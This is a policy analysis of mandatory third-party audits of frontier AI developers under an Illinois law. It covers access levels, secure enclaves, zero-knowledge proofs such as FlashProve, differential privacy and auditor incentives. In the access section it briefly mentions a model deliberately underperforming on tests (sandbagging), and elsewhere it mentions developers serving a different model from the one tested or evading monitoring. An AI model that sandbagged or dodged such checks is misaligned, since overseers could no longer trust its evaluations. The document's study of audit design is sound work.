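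The content of the developers' commitments is better evidence of their motives than the timing. A company preparing for the Illinois fine would want a trial audit of its safety framework, transparency reports and redactions. OpenAI instead brought in people to study alignment, monitoring and training, the areas where its systems had failed. This is evidence against the fine being the main cause. OpenAI's choice fits a response to incidents, but it fits an attempt to forestall stricter laws nearly as well, because legislators were worried about the same failures.

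There are too few companies for a comparison to settle the question. OpenAI and Anthropic announced evaluators while the other four signatories apparently did not, though all six faced the same federal pressure. Incidents could explain the difference, but so could other differences between the companies, since Nvidia mainly sells chips and Anthropic had worked with METR long before the breach. California's lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence if it brings out internal documents showing what OpenAI's managers hoped to gain by agreeing to let the assessors in.

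## Secrecy and proprietary information

Anthropic gave METR's embedded evaluators wide access but withheld customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. A company that had never broken a rule would have reason to withhold the same things. The fear of losing secrets is separate from the fear that an auditor will find a violation that leads to a fine, although a developer can have both and use the first to disguise the second.

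### What a developer could lose

A model's weights are usually a developer's most valuable file. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and, as Brundage and colleagues point out, without the safeguards around the public product. A theft would therefore endanger the public as well as the company.

Training methods are harder to protect because an auditor who learns one, such as a mix of data that worked, will still know it when they next work for a rival. This is a practical problem, since METR already has people working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

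Training data may be secret or licensed, and usage logs contain customers' conversations, which privacy law may forbid the developer to share. Detailed security documents would help an attacker find weaknesses. Safety test records also reveal a developer's plans, because developers run many of these tests on unannounced models.

Under American law, a company can generally refuse to give its lawyers' confidential advice to an opponent in court, but a developer may lose that right by showing the advice to an auditor, because courts have often treated auditors as outsiders. A confidentiality agreement does not reliably prevent this, and neither would an audit privilege that covered only the auditor's findings. Export controls may also bar foreign nationals from seeing some technical material, which would shrink the pool of possible auditors.

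None of these losses depends on the auditor finding a violation, so waiving fines would not reassure a developer that fears a leak. Even a perfect confidentiality agreement would not help a developer that fears the Illinois Attorney General, who receives the audit report anyway. The earlier condition for buying an audit used *k* for the expected loss from exposed secrets and gave it an invented value of $5 million. The expected loss would be that large if the secrets were worth $5 billion and the audit raised the chance of losing them by 0.1 percentage points.

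### How far secrecy limits audits

Auditors under New York City's hiring law often could not examine the software they were auditing. Most employers lease this software from a vendor, and *Null Compliance* notes that typically neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's underlying system or training data. Without that access, an auditor can calculate how often the software favours each group but can't easily find out why.

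This is weak evidence about secrecy. It comes from a footnote that gives no figures and refers to a forthcoming paper for details. The city also has no authority over developers based elsewhere, so it placed duties only on employers, and a vendor could turn an auditor away without giving a reason. The case is better evidence that a mandate should bind whoever holds the information. The Illinois mandate does, because it applies to frontier developers, which train their own models.

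The missing data that contract auditors reported in the 2022 survey and the limits on the Hugging Face investigators also show that outside scrutiny is narrow, but they don't show why.

Anthropic gave up most of its control over what METR publishes but kept the design of its models secret. This suggests that avoiding criticism was not the main reason for its exclusions, since a company with that aim would more naturally have kept control over publication and shared the design.

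There is less evidence that secrecy stops companies from commissioning audits at all. Secrecy reduced demand among British defence and security buyers but mattered little to the American companies surveyed about environmental audits in 1995. Neither group closely resembles frontier developers, and a factory's emissions records are worth much less to a rival than a training method.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

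Suppose that a developer claims its model cannot give expert-level help with a cyberattack.

An auditor who can only send queries can disprove a developer's claim that its model cannot write a working attack by getting the model to write one. If the attempts fail, the auditor knows only that those prompts did not work on that version. A filter may be blocking an ability the model has. Testing several versions with the filters off is more informative, but a better prompt might still succeed.

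An auditor with access to the model's internals can retrain it to stop refusing, which gives a better estimate of the worst it could do if the safeguards failed. They can also look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming on the test (sandbagging). They still would not know whether the company's staff were using a more dangerous version.

Records and interviews can show whether the team tested the version that the company released, and who approved the release. But an auditor who sees only records has to trust the test results in them.

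The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its duties. Much of that work could be done from records and interviews, without access to the model's weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret. Access to the weights would matter more if the law required the auditor to assess whether the model was safe.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. An auditor might correctly find that the main public model is well controlled but miss an internal tool with much broader permissions. Restricting the auditor's access makes this mistake more likely, even if everything the company shows the auditor is accurate.

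### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four grades, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each grade describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
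|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions with filters on and off, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least; partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, computing records, unredacted safety arguments, interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release rules | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
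| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine any process or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody designing the checks had thought of | Several million dollars a year |

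Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Secrecy becomes most difficult at AAL-3, because everything the company does is in scope by default.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their intellectual property. They guessed that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

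METR's access at Anthropic seems to meet much of the AAL-2 standard for documents and staff, but it cannot reach AAL-3 while METR cannot see the design of the models. The Illinois audit doesn't correspond exactly to any level, since the act entitles the auditor to "materials" but does not mention tests. An auditor under the act could receive the documents of an AAL-2 audit and still be unable to run the queries that AAL-1 requires.

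### Agreements, reading rooms and split teams

A non-disclosure agreement lets the developer sue if the auditor passes on confidential information, but it does not limit what the auditor sees. It is cheap to draw up, but a small auditing firm could not cover the loss if a secret worth billions leaked, and the developer may be unable to trace a leak to its source. The agreement can also suppress findings, as it did for auditors in the 2022 survey who said they could not share their results. A good agreement would define the secrets narrowly and leave the auditor free to report on the developer's conduct.

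Under on-site reading, the auditor works at the developer's offices, or on a monitored laptop that the developer supplies, and takes no copies away. The auditor can still see everything, but stealing a large file or a long document becomes much harder. This does not stop anyone from remembering a training method. Apart from the travel and supervision, the main drawback is that the developer can see which files the auditor opens, and so learns what the auditor is investigating.

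Brundage and colleagues want the testing environment to prevent the developer from watching, because a developer that has seen the test questions could train its model to pass. An auditor may therefore need to read documents on the developer's computers but run tests on a system that the developer cannot monitor.

Companies planning a merger often use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. A developer could similarly have one auditor read the training records, another examine security and a third interview staff, with a lead auditor who receives only their conclusions. Each person could then leak only part of the information. But splitting the work requires more people and can hide problems that no single auditor can see. The first auditor might see that version 4 of a model passed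 its tests while the second sees that the company released version 5, and neither would know that anything was wrong.

None of these arrangements depends on the size of the model. METR already uses Anthropic's offices and hardware to assess its frontier models.

### Redacted reports

Redacting an audit report keeps secrets from its readers without limiting what the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator receive the full report, while other staff and government bodies receive a lightly redacted one. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove.

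Without a statement from the auditor about the redactions, a reader cannot tell whether a redaction hides a server's address or the reason the auditor was worried. Such a statement would cost almost nothing, but the Illinois law does not require anything like it.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted from the computer's operator, even while the processor is using it. It can also issue a signed statement of which program it is running. A confidential test would work roughly like this:

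1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test and report only certain results.
2. The enclave proves to both of them that it is running that program.
3. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases the agreed results.

The audit runs on a chip that hides the developer's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. Hiding the questions matters in biosecurity, where publishing the questions and answers may be dangerous. Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and the auditor can't improvise as freely as on an ordinary computer, because the developer must agree to any change to the program.

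OpenMined has tested its PySyft software in this way with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, these pilots covered only small systems that were not in commercial use, and the method would have to become much more efficient to work on a frontier model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this to test scores. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the weights but would no longer match if they changed. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this, so the developer cannot adapt the model to the test. The developer then returns the model's score with a proof, which the auditor checks against the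 commitment.

For a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), generating the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. Those times are for texts of 512 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and cover only the operations that the system supports.

The largest zero-knowledge demonstration so far is probably FlashProve, which Anthropic published on 2 November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.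 Each proof was about 19 megabytes and took 17 to 21 seconds to check.

Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to produce a single proof on one H100. In batches of 24, the average falls to about nine seconds per proof.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the limits of FlashProve that Anthropic acknowledges. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than most real conversations contain, and works only on models that activate part of their network for each token. The time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and model design is among the things Anthropic will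 not show METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

Some systems give up secrecy or completeness. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply, including the model's random choices, but repeated proofs would eventually reveal the weights of a closed model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the model's layers, and does not claim that a small sample authenticates the whole reply.

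| System | Largest model shown | Hides the weights? | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Yes | By default, the next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B, 70 billion | Makes no such claim | A sample of the model's layers |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion | No; about 20,000 proofs would leak them | A whole reply, with up to 16,384 tokens of text |
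| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | Yes | A test score, for the supported operations |

All of these systems prove facts about calculations. None can prove that an executive waited for the test results before approving a release.

### Checking that the deployed model is the one tested

An auditor's test results are of little use if the company then serves customers a different model. The auditor could check that the two models match, either on site or with zero-knowledge proofs.

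During testing, the auditor would record a digital fingerprint of the weights on site. After release, the auditor would visit the company, choose some of the servers that answer customers, and watch staff compute the fingerprint of the weights on each. If the fingerprints match, those servers were running the tested model at that moment. The auditor would learn something about how the company runs its servers but would never see the weights. This check would take a few days of work and is already possible for a model of any size. However, the auditor would have to trust that the screen shows what the server is really doing, and the company could change the model the next day.

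With a system like FlashProve, the developer would publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights before testing and prove that the auditor's test results came from those weights. After the release, the auditor would send prompts through ordinary customer accounts and ask for proofs only once the replies had arrived, so the developer could not tell in advance which replies it would have to prove. If the developer secretly used another model for 5% of requests, checking 100 random replies would have a 99.4% chance of exposing it. For 1% of requests, the chance would be 63%. Proving one request in 10,000 would add only about 0.7% to the developer's GPU time, even if proving a request took 72 times the normal GPU time.

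An honest developer could still fail the check. FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and makes no random choices. Solberg reports that this version's highest-scoring token differed from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. To prevent this, the developer would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the auditor would have to accept a looser match, which would also make substitution easier.

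On-site checking is the practical choice for now, though proofs would be better at catching a company that behaves well only during visits. Neither method, as described, covers the filters and standing instructions around the model. Loosening a filter would leave the fingerprint of the weights unchanged, but Brundage and colleagues warn that it can substantially change how easily people misuse a system.

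### Differential privacy and how a developer can exploit it

Differential privacy protects the people whose records appear in a dataset, not a developer's weights or methods. It could let an auditor learn from customer conversations that the company is not allowed to share. For example, the auditor might ask how often a safeguard failed in real use, and a trusted service would return a statistic with random noise added.

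The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon. Changing one person's record can alter the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^epsilon, about 2.7 when epsilon is 1 and about 1.1 when it is 0.1. A smaller epsilon means more noise: with 1,000 records, a common method would shift a failure rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points when epsilon is 1 and 1 percentage point when it is 0.1. The audit has a fixed total of epsilon to divide among its statistics, so making one more accurate makes another less accurate.

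*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that knows how the auditor has divided this total and which results the auditor will follow up most. To reduce the harm the auditor is likely to notice, the developer moves its safety work away from statistics that are noisy or that nobody will pursue.

The worked example has three kinds of harm, each starting at 1. The auditor's view of each harm is its share of follow-up work multiplied by 1 − *e*^(−epsilon). The developer adds safety work until the cost of a little more equals the exposure it would remove.

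| | Equal attention | More attention to the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-up work | One third each | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Epsilon | 1 each | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Developer's safety effort | 0.177 each | 0.375, 0.049, 0.049 |
| Harm that remains | 0.838 each | 0.687, 0.952, 0.952 |

Noise alone reduces the developer's effort. With equal attention and no noise, the same formula gives an effort of about 0.258 on each harm and leaves each harm at 0.773 instead of 0.838. When the auditor concentrates on the first harm, the developer almost abandons the other two, and total harm rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59. Burnat and Davidson still prefer this arrangement because in their example they weight the first harm three times as heavily as each of the others, and the weighted total falls from 4.19 to 3.97.

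An auditor who expects this response can divide the total better. In Burnat and Davidson's simulations where some harms mattered more than others, their method reduced poorly observed harm by 13% to 20% compared with simply favouring the most important harms. They did not test a real model or developer, and whether developers respond this way is unknown. Their model also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the noise. A developer that ran the service itself could add noise wherever it had most to hide.

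An auditor could also keep the follow-up plan secret, or choose the cases at random after the developer has finished its safety work. Either approach would remove much of the developer's advantage, though the model covers neither.

### Whether secrecy is a pretext

Sceptics have good reason to doubt developers' claims of secrecy. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. *Null Compliance* describes how firms manage legal risk by limiting access to what they know. A developer usually decides what counts as a secret, and a memo that records a skipped safety test may also describe an unreleased model.

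Audits still carry a security risk, because each auditor with access adds a person whom a spy could bribe or deceive and a laptop that must be protected. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues, who think there have probably been more cases that nobody has made public.

Whether a developer's refusal is reasonable depends a lot on what the auditor asked for. A developer can sensibly refuse to hand over a copy of its weights, and the audit loses little if the auditor can test the model on the developer's premises. It is much harder to justify withholding a release checklist or the minutes of the meeting that approved a launch. These documents contain few technical secrets, which the developer could black out, and are among the best evidence of whether it kept its promises.

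An auditor can also test the excuse by offering a remedy for the stated danger. If a developer says that documents might leak, the auditor can offer to read them in a locked room at the developer's offices. A developer that still refuses probably has a different concern. It may be hiding a violation, or it may fear that showing its lawyers' advice to an auditor, even in a locked room, would end the legal protection for that advice.

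Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they want an arbitrator to settle disputes. Drawing adverse conclusions would be stricter than the practice in European platform audits, where auditors often withheld their opinion. If an unexplained refusal counted as a failure, a developer with good records would have a strong reason to show them, but one with bad records might still refuse, because a refusal gives a regulator less to use in court than a documented violation.

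## Who would do the audits and who would check the auditors

A legal duty to be audited guarantees auditors some clients. But a company that doesn't want the audit it has to buy will look for a cheap and lenient auditor. Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no agency reviews the auditor's work.

### Why lenient auditors win business

Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep a satisfied client for five years. If a harsh report in the first year ends the relationship, the auditor loses $800,000 in expected profit. There are only a handful of developers, and the others may also avoid an auditor known for harsh reports.

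Credit rating agencies, like auditors, face a temptation to favor the companies that pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011) of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

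In 2002 the US Congress put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body, but it let the companies go on choosing and paying them. It also declined to make companies change auditors periodically, although three former chairmen of the financial regulator had testified in favour. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so they tested such a reform.

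### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures water and air pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution board. The system had safeguards that Illinois lacks. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. A factory that submitted no audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

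By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, while the required measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements and made up the figures.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution board at 473 factories. They placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

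1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

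Late in the second year the colleges also remeasured pollution at some of the factories under the old rules, which the auditors did not expect. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading just under the limit let the factory pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

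The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones. Some misreporting remained, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings under the new rules were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

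About six months after the last audits, pollution had also fallen by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern fits the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The average depends somewhat on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

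The trial did not increase the number of audits. Between 64% and 74% of factories submitted one each year, with no significant difference between the two groups, even though audits were free under the new rules. Some of the factories that did not submit one had closed or were not covered, and the rest usually claimed to be exempt, as employers did in New York City. The board's threats were real, since about a tenth of the factories had lost their utilities at least once, for any reason, in the year before the trial. The number of audits may not have changed because free audits that were also more honest attracted some factories and put off others.

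### Applying the method to frontier developers

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered most. There is weaker evidence about two of them. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other, because rechecks do little if a factory can still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it, and an auditor can take a higher fee without doing better work.

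Illinois could copy the first two changes by charging each large developer a levy and assigning it an auditor from an approved pool. Donations to METR already work a little like Gujarat's central fund, except that the developer still decides whether to give METR access.

Rechecking is harder for AI. A second team can measure smoke again and compare it with a numerical limit, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a developer's plan for biological risks is good enough. Much of the Illinois audit concerns simpler facts, such as whether a team tested the version of the model that the company released, and a second auditor could check those from the same records. With eight large developers, rechecking 20% of the audits would cover only one or two companies a year. Rechecking 20% of the findings in every audit would be better, although it would expose each developer's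 secrets to another group of outsiders.

### Paying auditors for what they catch

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both eyes open* that rewarding auditors for each violation they find could destroy the market for good audits, even though it looks like an easy way to make auditors diligent. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whoever is doing best. Their model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that pays the auditors but cannot tell good ones from bad ones.

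Each auditor first decides whether to be careful or careless. A careful auditor spends more on tools and staff, so it loses 1 unit of money before any government payment. In the main example, it has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A careless auditor breaks even and catches none.

The companies can see which kind of auditor they have. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is careful. Skipping safety work lets a company develop a new product 1.5 times as fast, but carries a 60% risk of disaster. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

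Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay auditors. Under "Bounty Incentives", an auditor receives 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. Under "Vigilant Incentives", every auditor receives 1.2 units but must return them if it missed an unsafe company. The table shows an auditor's profit in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the companies do | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
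|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Some companies behave safely only when their auditor is careful. Under the bounty, a careful auditor loses money on these companies because it finds nothing to report. Auditors therefore learn to be careless, and the companies stop behaving safely. A bigger bounty would not help for long. If it were above about 1.67, careful auditors would make a profit while the companies were always unsafe, but that profit would vanish once the companies responded by behaving safely.

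Under Vigilant Incentives, a careful auditor that deters companies from unsafe behaviour keeps its payment and makes a profit of 0.2, while a careless one must return the payment. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful. The scheme works less well if companies are always safe, because careless auditors then earn more than careful ones. In the simulations, some auditors become careless, and unsafe behaviour can return.

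Bova and colleagues add that a bounty tempts auditors to invent or exaggerate violations. They warn that ranking auditors by the number of violations they report would act as a bounty. The bonus in Gujarat avoided this problem because it rewarded auditors for readings that matched the colleges' own, whether or not those readings showed a violation.

### What the model assumes

This model assumes that the government can force every company to use an auditor and that it later finds out whenever a careless auditor missed something. The second assumption is very demanding. If the government discovers only some misses, a careless auditor keeps its payment the rest of the time. In a simple extension of the model, being careful is then worthwhile for the auditor only if the payment multiplied by the chance of discovery is greater than the extra cost of a careful audit. If the payment is 1.2 times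 that cost, the government must discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovers 10%, the payment must be more than ten times that cost.

Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently. Such a government would already know much of what it wanted the auditors to find out.

The model also leaves out bribery and collusion, and it assumes that companies can judge an auditor's quality when the government can't. The journal version, Bova's *Both eyes open* (2024), which renames the bounties "Adversarial Incentives", reports that paying auditors helps less when there are about ten AI companies instead of 50, but that having only about ten auditors makes no difference. The number of large frontier developers is probably closer to ten than to 50, so the scheme would presumably help less than the main results suggest.

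Illinois would need new legislation to try this, because its auditors keep their fees even if they miss violations. The legislature would also have to make clear that taking back a fee for a missed violation does not break the ban on fees that depend on the audit's result.

### When a public body should do the audit

A government could avoid the problem of paying private auditors by doing the audits itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared eight American audit regimes and the European regime for online platforms to see when governments do this. Public bodies tended to be more involved when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, companies' claims were expensive to check, and the auditor had to see sensitive information. They were also more involved in industries dominated by a few companies.

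In aviation, a public body helps to write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, which are less dangerous and far more numerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body supervises the auditors.

Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in tests for AI models' most dangerous abilities, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and simpler tests to private firms under public oversight. The Illinois audit mainly covers governance, so they would presumably accept a private auditor for it, but Illinois has left out the public oversight.

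They also estimated how many auditing staff a US public body would need by scaling staff numbers in other fields to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Field | Public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
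| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities, telecoms devices, accounting | 30 or fewer in each | Under 30 in each |

Stein and colleagues conclude that auditing AI would require hundreds of staff if its risks resemble those of nuclear power or aviation. They call the figures rough, and the range from under 30 to 2,000 supports that. Industry revenue is also a strange basis for the calculation, because the estimate would double if developers' revenue doubled, even if there were no more companies or models to audit.

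Another of their estimates may be more useful. They assume that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Testing eight developers for three threats (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) would then take up to 288 people if all the work happened at once, or fewer if teams moved from one developer to the next.

Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing in each industry but did not measure how well those audits prevent harm, so their comparison does not show that public audits work better.

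### Whether Illinois will have enough auditors

There is no official list of qualified auditors, because Illinois does not license them and California's register is not ready. The specialist teams already working inside developers are small, with six people each from METR and Apollo Research.

Suppose that eight developers owe an audit in 2028, and each audit takes six people four months. That is 16 person-years of work, which about 16 full-time auditors could do in a year if the audits were spread out. The act allows this because it sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also form consortia or hire subcontractors. An accounting firm could examine the records while a specialist group judged the technical evidence.

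On these assumptions, there will probably be enough people for audits based on documents and interviews. Thoroughly testing every developer's models for every major danger as well could take a few hundred specialists, and that many are much less likely to be available.

Stricter independence rules would reduce the supply of auditors. Transluce and Goodfire already work on OpenAI's tests and models, so either could be reviewing its own work if it later audited the company. Illinois would allow such an audit, but a stricter law would not. Many people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer, so a ban on auditing a former employer would rule out some of the best candidates.

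The fees would support only a small market. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, eight audits would bring in $2.4 million to $4.8 million a year at the lowest assurance level and at least $8 million at the next. If four specialist firms shared the work equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income from frontier audits. A large accounting firm could afford to lose the audit, but it might not want to annoy a technology company that also buys tax advice and consulting from it.

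### Licensing and inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for different skills, so a firm might qualify to audit information security but not biological risks. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002. That board decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. The AI version would write standards for the government to approve and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

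The Illinois regime lacks agreed auditing standards. Without them, an oversight body would struggle to prove that an auditor had done a bad job.

Some legislators have already chosen licensing. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. A Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a pilot program.

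AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically still choose and pay these organisations. The Gujarat trial supports this, because the auditors who reported false readings all had state certificates. A licence can keep out incompetent auditors, but it gives licensed firms no reason to risk upsetting a client.

Brundage and colleagues therefore also call for standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and full disclosure of financial ties between auditors and developers. They also want a cooling-off period when people move from a developer to an auditor or the other way, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient with it. California's law only partly addresses this problem.

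### Liability and safe harbours

A legislature could also fine auditors for missing violations, or let injured people sue them. For the auditor who would lose $800,000 by writing a harsh report, the penalty would have to be more than $16 million to outweigh that loss if a deliberate omission had a 5% chance of coming to light. Few small audit firms could pay that much. If rechecks raised the chance to 20%, a penalty of just over $4 million would be enough. Assigning auditors independently of the developer would work better still, because the auditor would no longer lose the client by being honest.

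Heavy liability can also make auditors too cautious. They may refuse difficult work or decline to give an opinion, as some auditors of online platforms did in Europe. A sensible rule would punish an auditor for hiding a violation or skipping agreed checks, but excuse an honest mistake made while following the standards.

Brundage and colleagues want a safe harbour, or conditional legal protection, for good-faith auditing and safety research, available only to auditors who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which people injured by a model might have nobody to sue because a favourable audit protects the developer from lawsuits and a safe harbour protects the auditor. Under Connecticut's pilot, an IVO's certificate would help a developer in court without fully protecting it.

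### Audits that expire

A developer might release a new model a month after passing its audit. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For example, a finding that a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks would lapse if the developer changed the filter, while a finding that the safety team has the power to stop a release could last until the company reorganised its management.

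One proposal is to combine periodic audits of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents and automated checks on whatever changes daily. The Illinois act has no rule about when an audit's findings stop being valid. A customer who reads the report on the developer's website ten months after the audit may not know how much of it still applies.

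Extra reviews would cost money and take up the time of scarce auditors. If a developer released six models a year, a full audit of each would be unrealistic, but an auditor could examine only the changes that affected its earlier findings.

### Making insurers responsible

AI Frontiers would replace verifiers chosen by the developer with mandatory liability insurance. The developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that overlooked a danger to win business would have to pay the resulting claims, so it would have a good reason to send a demanding auditor.

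This should work best for harms that are common enough to produce claims and small enough for an insurer to cover. If a policy covers losses up to $1 billion, the insurer would pay the same for a $1 billion disaster as for a $50 billion one, and would have no financial reason to care about the difference. The Illinois law targets disasters of this size. They are also rare, so a careless insurer could collect premiums for many years before it had to pay out.

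### The case against a mandate

Many objections to audit mandates are about cost. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $600,000 audit is 0.12% of revenue, so the fee is a weak objection for the companies that Illinois covers. Staff time, delay and exposed secrets could cost them more than the fee.

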